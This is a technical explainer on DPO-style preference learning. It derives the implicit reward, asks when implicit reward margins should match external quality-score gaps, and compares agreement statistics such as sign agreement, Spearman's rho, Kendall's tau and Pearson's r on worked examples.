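# Agreement between external quality scores and implicit reward margins in preference learning

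## Preference pairs, quality scores and the reward a policy implies

Preference learning is a stage in training a large language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It uses comparisons, each recording that one response to a prompt is better than another. A developer can use these comparisons to train a second network, a reward model, which assigns a number to any response, and can then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

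A model trained to favour some responses over others has an implied reward for each response, which is how much more likely it makes that response than the model it started from does. Any two responses to a prompt therefore have two gaps: the gap in implied reward, and the gap in the score that a reward model, another language model or a person gives them. The theory behind DPO gives a reason to expect the two gaps to match. Whether they match in trained models has to be tested, and that first requires exact definitions.

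### Pairs and their scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). The pair records which response was preferred, but not by how much. A quality score is a number given to a response by something outside the policy, which is the language model being trained. The difference between the two responses' scores shows the size of the preference.

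Quality scores can come from reward models, judge models or human raters. A typical reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number instead of text. A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade a response against a written rubric. Human raters can also grade on a scale, but often they only say which response they prefer. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) lists five earlier preference datasets with human labels. Four of them have numerical ratings. The largest, Anthropic's Helpful dataset with 118,263 pairs, has only rankings, so its pairs have no score gap until a reward model or judge model scores the responses.

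The external margin of a pair is the quality score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Many papers call it the explicit reward margin, and some take its absolute value. Keeping the sign is more informative because, when the labels and scores come from different sources, a negative margin means that the rejected response received the higher score.

UltraFeedback is the standard scored dataset. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models respond to each, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then graded every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), with all four responses in one prompt so that it would judge them by the same standard. In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score from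 1 to 10.

Each response has at least two quality scores from the same judge, the average of the four aspects and the overall mark, and these may give different gaps between the same two responses. Cui and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on the two kinds of score and found that they performed similarly on three human-labelled test sets. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the model trained on overall marks picked the human favourite 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the model trained on aspect averages. They suspect that the judge's standard drifted because it graded responses one at a time.

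They also compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three students on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while random guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. On this evidence, GPT-4 predicts one student's verdict about as well as another student does, but both are wrong more than 40% of the time.

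DPO needs two responses per prompt, and UltraFeedback has four. The team behind Zephyr, an open chat model, made a binarised version that later studies often reuse. It takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives its size as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Because the rejected response may be the runner-up or the worst of the four, the external margin can be close to zero or a large part of the scale, but the binary label is the same in both cases.

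For some experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses. It sampled five responses per prompt from the model about to be trained, scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. Several datasets with "UltraFeedback" in their names were made this way. A margin reported on UltraFeedback may therefore come from GPT-4's rubric scores or from a reward model's scores on quite different responses.

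### From a reward to a policy and back

To connect scores with probabilities one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a latent reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

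Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and each extra unit of reward difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable under this formula.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older route, the next step is to train the policy $\pi$ for high reward while holding it near a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

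$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

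This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Put both terms under one expectation, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

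The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward.

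Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards:

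$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Since the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but this difference, the intractable term never enters. The first part of the reward is the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi_\theta$, optimal or not, it is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

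and the implicit margin of a pair is $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The word "reward" is fair even for a half-trained policy. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, point out, if one puts $\hat r_\theta$ back into the objective as the reward, the optimal policy that comes out is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Every policy is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward. It does not follow that this reward resembles what a human or a reward model would say; only at the exact optimum for a given reward must the implicit margin equal the gap in that reward.

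Without the prompt-only term, implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so preference data is not enough to distinguish them. If an answer to one question has an implicit reward of 0.5 and an answer to another has 0.2, this does not show that the first answer is better.

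Putting the implicit margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training then needs two models in memory, the policy and its reference, instead of the four needed by the older method, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong order. The loss does not use the quality scores themselves. Some variants subtract a target margin from the implicit margin inside $\sigma$, so the loss treats a pair as even when the chosen response leads by the target margin rather than by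 zero.

### One pair in numbers

This example uses $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), so values such as $-45$ are ordinary for a short answer. Suppose training has changed the log-probabilities of one pair of responses as follows, and a judge has graded both out of ten.

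| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −45 | −50 | 5 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −52 | 12 |
| Change | +5 | −2 | 7 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Quality score from the judge | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The implicit margin is 0.7, which the logistic function converts to a preference probability of about 0.67, or odds of two to one for the chosen response. The chosen response has become about 150 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about seven times less likely. The preference is still modest because the margin multiplies the logarithms of these changes by a $\beta$ of only 0.1.

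The external margin of 2 and the implicit margin are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show that the judge is almost three times as sure as the policy. The implicit margin is a difference in log-probability multiplied by $\beta$, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as log-odds. The external margin is a number of steps on a rubric, and the instruction to grade from 1 to 10 doesn't fix how often people would prefer an 8 to a 6, or make the step from 5 to 7 worth as much as the step from 8 to 10. The implicit margin also depends on $\beta$, which has no effect on the judge's scores. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ for summarisation. With that value, the same log-probabilities would give an implicit margin of 3.5 and a preference probability of 0.97, while the external margin would stay at 2.

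Reward models are more like the policy in this respect, because developers usually fit them with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a gap in their outputs also estimates log-odds. But scales still differ between scorers and between datasets. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on several datasets at once and wanted it to account for score gaps, they first had to rescale the gaps to lie between 0 and 1, because the mismatched scales could make training unstable.

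Margins can also differ in sign, which no change of units can reconcile. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show a pair from the SimPO training data on which the reward model's margin is 6.2 and the language model's implicit margin is −5.5. If both margins are read as log-odds, each implies near-certainty that a different response is better. The response that the reward model scored lower was the correct answer.

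### A reward without a reference policy

Meng and colleagues object to DPO's implicit reward because it depends on the reference policy, whereas generation uses only the trained policy's own probabilities. A response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than its rival and still be less likely under the trained policy. In their experiments, implicit reward and average log-likelihood ranked the two responses in the same order in only about half of the training pairs after DPO.

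Their replacement, the SimPO reward, is the length-normalised log-probability multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The division matters because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. With raw totals, a long chosen response could overtake a short rejected one only if the model inflated the probability of long text in general, and when Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation they did get longer and worse responses. One can also regard this reward as a relative of DPO's, as Huang and colleagues do: if the reference policy gave every token the same probability, its contribution per token would be a constant and would cancel within a pair. The SimPO loss includes a target margin. Values of $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and target margins between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well in the original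 experiments. The larger $\beta$ is no sign of a stronger tie to a reference, since there is none; it only scales an average per token, which is a far smaller number than a total over a whole response.

The two implicit rewards can rank the pair in the table in opposite orders. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 80, their average log-probabilities per token under the trained policy are −0.8 and −0.65. With $\beta=2$, the SimPO margin is then −0.3, while the DPO margin for the same policy and text is +0.7. A study that reports agreement with "the implicit margin" therefore has to state which one it uses. Below, the term refers to DPO's version unless SimPO is named.

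The difference is clearest before training. DPO starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every response, and the implicit margin, which depends on the log of that ratio, is 0 for every pair. The implied preference is therefore 0.5 whether a judge scores the two responses 9 and 2 or 7 and 7. This is true even if the model already strongly favours one response. In the table, the reference policy makes the chosen response about 150 times as likely as the rejected one, but DPO's margin still starts at 0 because it measures only change from the reference. SimPO's margin need not start at 0, and for this pair it starts at −0.55.

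Implicit margins are zero when the policy and the reference are the same model, so computing them for a dataset before training on it requires a policy that already differs from the reference. *Less is More* (2025) does this with little compute by running DPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 base model with 2,000 randomly selected pairs. The original model serves as the reference and the trained one as the policy, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward, supplies the external margins. Chen and colleagues start with a model that has been through DPO once, use it to generate several responses to each prompt, and label those with the highest and lowest implicit reward (after a correction for length) as chosen and rejected. For the next round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference, which resets the implicit margin of every pair to zero.

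## What exact agreement would mean and what it requires

External and implicit margins can agree in sign, order or size. Agreement in sign means that both margins of a pair favour the same response. Agreement in order applies to a set of pairs and means that whenever one pair has a larger external margin than another, it also has a larger implicit margin. Agreement in size means that the two margins of each pair are equal when expressed in the same units. Suppose that three pairs have external margins of 1, 2 and 3. The table compares these with four possible sets of implicit margins.

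| Implicit margins | Same sign | Same order | Same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | No | No |
| −3, −2, −1 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No, all are half as large |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is possible only because preference datasets list each pair once, with the chosen response first. If they also listed every pair in reverse, with both margins negated, then margins that ranked the pairs in the same order would also have to agree in sign.

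Agreement in sign requires only that the implicit reward margin favor the response with the higher quality score. Agreement in order also requires every step on the quality scale to represent the same difference in quality, which a rubric does not guarantee. Agreement in size further requires score differences and margins to share a unit. All three comparisons work across prompts because margins, unlike single implicit rewards, contain no term that depends only on the prompt.

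### Why the margins match at the optimum

The formula for the optimal policy implies agreement in size. A shorter argument gives the same result without the formula. Take the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, and move a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from $y_l$ to $y_w$. Expected reward changes by $\varepsilon$ times the reward's margin. To first order, the penalty changes by $\varepsilon$ times the implicit margin. The objective therefore changes by

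$$\varepsilon\Big\{\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]-\big[\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big\}$$

At an optimum, the reward margin between two responses equals the implicit margin. If the reward margin were larger, moving a little probability from the second response to the first would improve the policy, and if it were smaller, moving probability the other way would. Such a move is always possible because the optimal policy keeps a non-zero probability on every response that the reference can produce.

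Conversely, if the two margins are equal for every pair of responses to a prompt, the implicit reward and the true reward differ only by a constant for that prompt. The policy must then be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which makes it optimal. Equality on a single pair per prompt shows much less, because many policies give that pair the same margin.

### Three responses in numbers

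Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. The reference policy gives B a much higher probability than A or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.739 | 1.631 | 0.300 |
| Optimal probability | 0.277 | 0.611 | 0.112 |
| Implicit reward | 1.018 | 0.018 | −0.982 |

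The third row sums to 2.670, and dividing its entries by this total gives the optimal probabilities. Each implicit reward is below the true reward by 0.982, the logarithm of 2.670. The margins therefore match exactly, with A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2.

B is still the most likely response. The reference made it six times as likely as A, and a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in A's favour by only $e$, leaving B about 2.2 times as likely. A would overtake B only if $\beta$ were below about 0.56. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal probabilities are 0.536, 0.435 and 0.029. The implicit margins do not change, because the differences between the log-probability ratios double while $\beta$ halves. Perfect agreement between the margins can therefore occur with quite different policies, including one that usually produces the second-best answer.

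### The scorer and the scale

The proof equates the implicit margin with the margin of the reward that training optimised. Measured against a different scorer, the implicit margin is off on each pair by exactly the difference between that scorer's margin and the training reward's. A policy can therefore be optimal for its annotators' preferences and still agree poorly with a reward model, because the annotators and the reward model disagree. DPO has no explicit training reward, so the relevant reward is whichever one, if any, generated the labels.

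The scale matters less because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. An analyst who computes implicit margins with a different $\beta$ from the one used in training multiplies every margin by the same factor. This breaks agreement in size but not in sign or order. However, multiplying by a single factor cannot convert scores from a rubric with uneven steps into log-odds.

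### Limits of the policy and the data

The proof also assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can express only a small part of all possible rewards as implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then selects, from the rewards the model can express, the one whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each comparison weighted by its frequency in the data. DPO finds the true reward if the model can express it. Otherwise, the reward it selects depends on which comparisons are common in the data.

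Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a trained policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The trained policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, apart from a shared constant. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose true margin is 1, DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. The first response's implicit reward is then about 2 higher than the second's, although its true reward is 1 lower. The average true reward also falls below that of the reference policy. More data would not help, since the result already assumes unlimited labels from a Bradley-Terry model and exact minimisation of the loss.

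Reinforcement learning on the true reward would do better in this example, but its margins would not all match either. The formula that Gopalan and colleagues derive for large $\beta$ gives $\beta\theta=-0.5$. The resulting policy has a higher average reward than the reference and the correct margin of 1 between the second and first responses, but it puts the first response 0.5 below the third, when it should be 1 above. No value of $\theta$ can put both better responses above the worst one. When the policy class is too small, even the best policy in it can have margins with the opposite sign to those of the reward it maximises.

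It is hard to say how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues note that such a model usually has many more parameters than training pairs, so it may well be able to fit their margins. The constraint then concerns how changing one pair's margin affects others. They also tested AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds a trainable offset for each response to represent the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO made Llama-3.1-8B 32% more accurate at ranking the pairs in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, compared with a 14% improvement from DPO. AuxDPO's larger gain fits their diagnosis, though the offsets might also help by absorbing mistaken labels.

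Coverage is a separate condition. If the dataset compares only A with B and C with D, it does not fix the margin between A and C. Extending agreement on pairs to the whole policy requires a chain of comparisons linking the responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a connected comparison graph. A dataset with one pair per prompt links only those two responses, so the margins for all others depend on generalisation. Broad coverage is not enough on its own. In the one-parameter example, the reference gives every response a probability of one third, and DPO can still reverse the order of the best two.

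### What one label per pair leaves out

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people shown A and B from the earlier example would choose A 73.1% of the time. If a dataset holds many independent judgements of this pair and a share $p$ of them favour A, the average DPO loss at an implicit margin $m$ is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(m)=p$, or $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1 for $p=0.731$. The size of the gap can be recovered only because a minority chose B. With only one label, $p$ is 1 and the slope is negative at every margin, so the loss has no minimum.

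| Implicit margin | Loss with 73.1% of labels for A | Loss with a single label for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 1.351 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.689 | 0.00005 |

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result that the log-odds of the preference minimise the loss and are infinite when the preference is certain.

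Labels from a reward model are usually deterministic. The response with the higher score always wins, so asking the same scorer again adds nothing. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO on such data keeps pushing the implicit margin up instead of settling at the reward model's margin. Their metric for selecting training pairs nonetheless uses the reward model's margin as its target. Preserving the size of the score gap in binary labels would require sampling them with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

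Human labels are noisier, which helps a model estimate the size of a preference. Even with one label per pair, it can do this by pooling judgements on many similar pairs, but it loses that information if it fits every label separately. Large gaps are hard to estimate even then. A reward gap of 6.2, like the one in the pair that Huang and colleagues printed, implies that about one judgement in 500 goes the other way, so a few dozen labels would not be enough to distinguish it from a gap of 10.

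Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) further conclude in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, with two responses and one label per prompt, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy for any positive $\beta$, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near its starting point does not affect where the minimum lies. Trained models stay near the reference because developers stop training early or use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters. Hu and colleagues object that the derivation of DPO from reward maximisation includes no such constraints, so adding them obscures the link between the two. The finite margins measured after ordinary DPO therefore depend partly on the learning rate and the number of steps. They may still correlate with score gaps, for instance if large differences in quality are easier to learn, but the proof of equality gives no reason to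 expect the margins to equal the gaps.

### Preferences that no score can express

Repeated labels reveal the log-odds of each pair, but there may be no rewards whose differences match them. Differences between rewards add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73.1% of the time. The ranking has no cycle, but the log-odds of A over C are 1, not the 2 that rewards would require. The closest rewards, by least squares, have gaps of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, each of which differs from the pair's log-odds by a third.

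Wills and colleagues measure this failure by going round the triangle. They add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which gives $1+1-1=1$ here and would give 0 for any set of rewards. The average of the squared sum over random triples of responses is the triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They then bound the excess risk, which is how far DPO's expected loss stays above the lowest that any predictor of pairwise preferences could reach. For the best score function $s$ in a class $\mathcal S$,

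$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;\tfrac18\,\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the margin that $s$ gives a pair, and $s^*$ is the score function whose margins are closest to the true log-odds. A larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small but does not affect the second. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess risk is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$, so a larger network cannot remove all of the error. With $\delta=0.1$ this lower bound is $\mathcal I/600$, which is 25 times smaller than the upper bound of $\mathcal I/24$. For a finite dataset, the upper bound gains a term for the complexity of the network class and another that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of labels.

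These results rest on assumptions that common datasets do not meet. The two responses in a pair must come independently from the same distribution, but every pair in the binarised UltraFeedback includes the best of four responses. The log-odds must have a finite mean square, which rules out preferences with probability 0 or 1, and therefore labels that follow a reward model's ranking. The explicit rates for neural networks also require the best score to vary smoothly with its input, and the finite-sample bound applies to networks with clipped outputs.

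Where the assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns agreement in sign. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the probability that the implicit margin favours the response a random judgement prefers, with half credit for ties. This accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess risk}}$ below the best attainable value, so even an excess risk of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. The best attainable value is below 100% because no ranking can match both the majority and minority judgements on a pair. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, it is 78% if people judge each pair equally often.

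A low loss is weak evidence that the implicit margin is the right size. If the true log-odds are 5 and the implicit margin is 8, the excess loss is only 0.014. The same error of 3 units on an evenly balanced pair gives an excess loss of 0.86, about sixty times as much. Training therefore does the least to correct the size of the margin when one response is far better than the other.

### Matching margins and likely responses

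Two critiques of DPO start from the fact that equal margins do not determine which response the policy is most likely to produce. Hu and colleagues judge a policy by whether it generates responses in proportion to people's preferences, so that the log-odds between two responses under the policy equal the log-odds of people preferring one to the other. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, that policy has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the reference already has these probabilities, DPO with $\beta=1$ still adds the rewards to the reference's log-probabilities, which moves the optimum to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, if a loss from a broad family that includes DPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already right.

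They also show that DPO concentrates all probability on the single best response as $\beta$ approaches zero. The implicit margins remain equal to the reward's margins throughout this collapse. The collapse is a failure for a developer who wants variety in proportion to preference, but not for one who wants the highest reward within some distance of the reference, because that is what the objective specifies.

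Yang and colleagues ask when the optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. It does so only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

For A and B in the first example, the left side is −1.79 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The theorem built on this condition states that DPO and reward-based reinforcement learning optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data.

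That claim is too strong. A and B violate the condition, yet their margins match exactly, and with enough noisy Bradley-Terry labels the optimal policy still minimises the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. The problem is in their proof, which uses Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient but counts only labels in favour of the chosen response to show that it is necessary. With these hard, one-way labels, the best margin is infinite for every pair, including pairs that meet the condition. The hard labels therefore separate DPO from reward-based training here, while the condition determines whether the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

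In their measurements for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, the condition failed on 45.5% of pairs. The reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged 0.20, while the reference's log-probability gap had a standard deviation of 46.69, so even multiplying the reward by ten would leave its contribution comparatively small. For many pairs, a policy could therefore match the reward model's margins perfectly and still assign the rejected response a higher probability.

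Yang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, before training it on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's, the length-adjusted win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. CPO subtracts a target margin inside the loss, so at its optimum the implicit margin exceeds the reward's margin by that amount. At $\beta=1$, A becomes more likely than B only if the implicit margin exceeds 1.79, whereas agreement in size requires it to be exactly 1.

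## How agreement is measured

The usual statistics can differ widely on the same data, as these five invented pairs show. Each pair comes from a different prompt, and every external margin is positive because the response with the higher score is labeled as preferred. Rank 1 is the smallest margin in a column.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | External rank | Implicit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
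| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In the formulas below, $d_i$ is the external margin of pair $i$, $m_i$ is its implicit margin and $n$ is the number of pairs.

### Six diagnostics on the same data

Sign agreement is the share of pairs in which both margins favour the same response:

$$A=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[d_i m_i>0]$$

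Agreement is 80% here because the quality scores and implicit margins disagree only on pair 4. It would still be 80% if pair 4's implicit margin were −40, because the measure doesn't depend on size.

Many papers report a related measure, reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It compares the policy with the label instead of the score, so it can differ from agreement with the score when the rejected response has the higher score. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a reward accuracy of 73.60% for its variant of DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and a mean implicit margin of 0.74, against 0.54 for ordinary DPO. A mean margin does not measure agreement, because it does not use the scores and a few large values can dominate it. In the five pairs, the mean margin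 is 1.64, and pair 5 alone contributes 1.2 of that.

Spearman's rho tests agreement in order. It compares the external rank $R_i$ of each pair with its implicit rank $S_i$. Without ties the formula is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i(R_i-S_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho=1-84/120=0.30$. Pair 4 accounts for 9 of the 14.

Kendall's tau also tests order, but it takes the pairs two at a time, which makes ten comparisons here. A comparison is concordant if the pair with the larger external margin also has the larger implicit margin, and discordant if it has the smaller one. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of concordant and discordant comparisons, and let $T_d$ and $T_m$ be the numbers tied only in the external or only in the implicit margin. The version with a correction for ties, tau-b, is

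$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_d)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

Six comparisons are concordant and four discordant, so tau is 0.20. Without ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of concordant comparisons, here 60%. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses tau-b to measure how well a reward function reproduces a person's ranking of behaviours. Multiplying all the returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the coefficient. Multiplying implicit margins by a positive number doesn't affect agreement either, but adding a constant can, because the preference changes direction at zero. Subtracting 10 from every implicit margin in the table would leave rho and tau unchanged but reduce sign agreement to 0%.

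Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2\,\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Pearson's r is about 0.62 for the five pairs, twice as high as rho, because pair 5 supplies 8.28 of the 8.98 in the numerator. If that pair's implicit margin were 2 instead of 6, the ranks would stay the same and so would rho and tau, but r would fall to 0.25. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to evaluate machine-translation metrics, gives a similar warning, with an example in which one distant point raises r to 0.99 while Kendall's tau is 0.82. Unlike rho, r reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line, but that line need not pass through zero, so even $r=1$ does not guarantee that the two values for a pair have the same size or sign.

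Agreement in size needs a measure of distance. When the units differ, an analyst can first convert the scores with a single factor $a$ and then take the mean gap that remains:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_i|m_i-a\,d_i|,\qquad a=\frac{\sum_i d_i m_i}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

This $a$ is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin, so the conversion preserves signs when $a$ is positive. For the five pairs, $a$ is 0.87 and the mean gap is 1.45. The mean absolute implicit margin is 1.8, so the scores explain little of the margins' size. If both margins are already in log-odds, rescaling is unnecessary and would hide a real mismatch. Without rescaling, the gap here is 1.46.

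A scatter plot of the two margins shows all three grades of agreement at once. With the external margin on the horizontal axis and the implicit margin on the vertical axis, pairs whose margins agree in sign lie in the upper right or lower left quadrant. The points lie on a rising curve if both margins rank the pairs in the same order, and on the diagonal if the margins are equal. The plot also shows what produced a correlation, such as a single distant point or a dense cluster near zero, where small errors change the ranking. *Less is More* presents this plot along with the separate distribution of each margin, and finds many pairs close to zero.

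These differences also appear in real evaluations. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained two variants of DPO on judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. They then compared implicit margins with UltraFeedback score gaps on test pairs.

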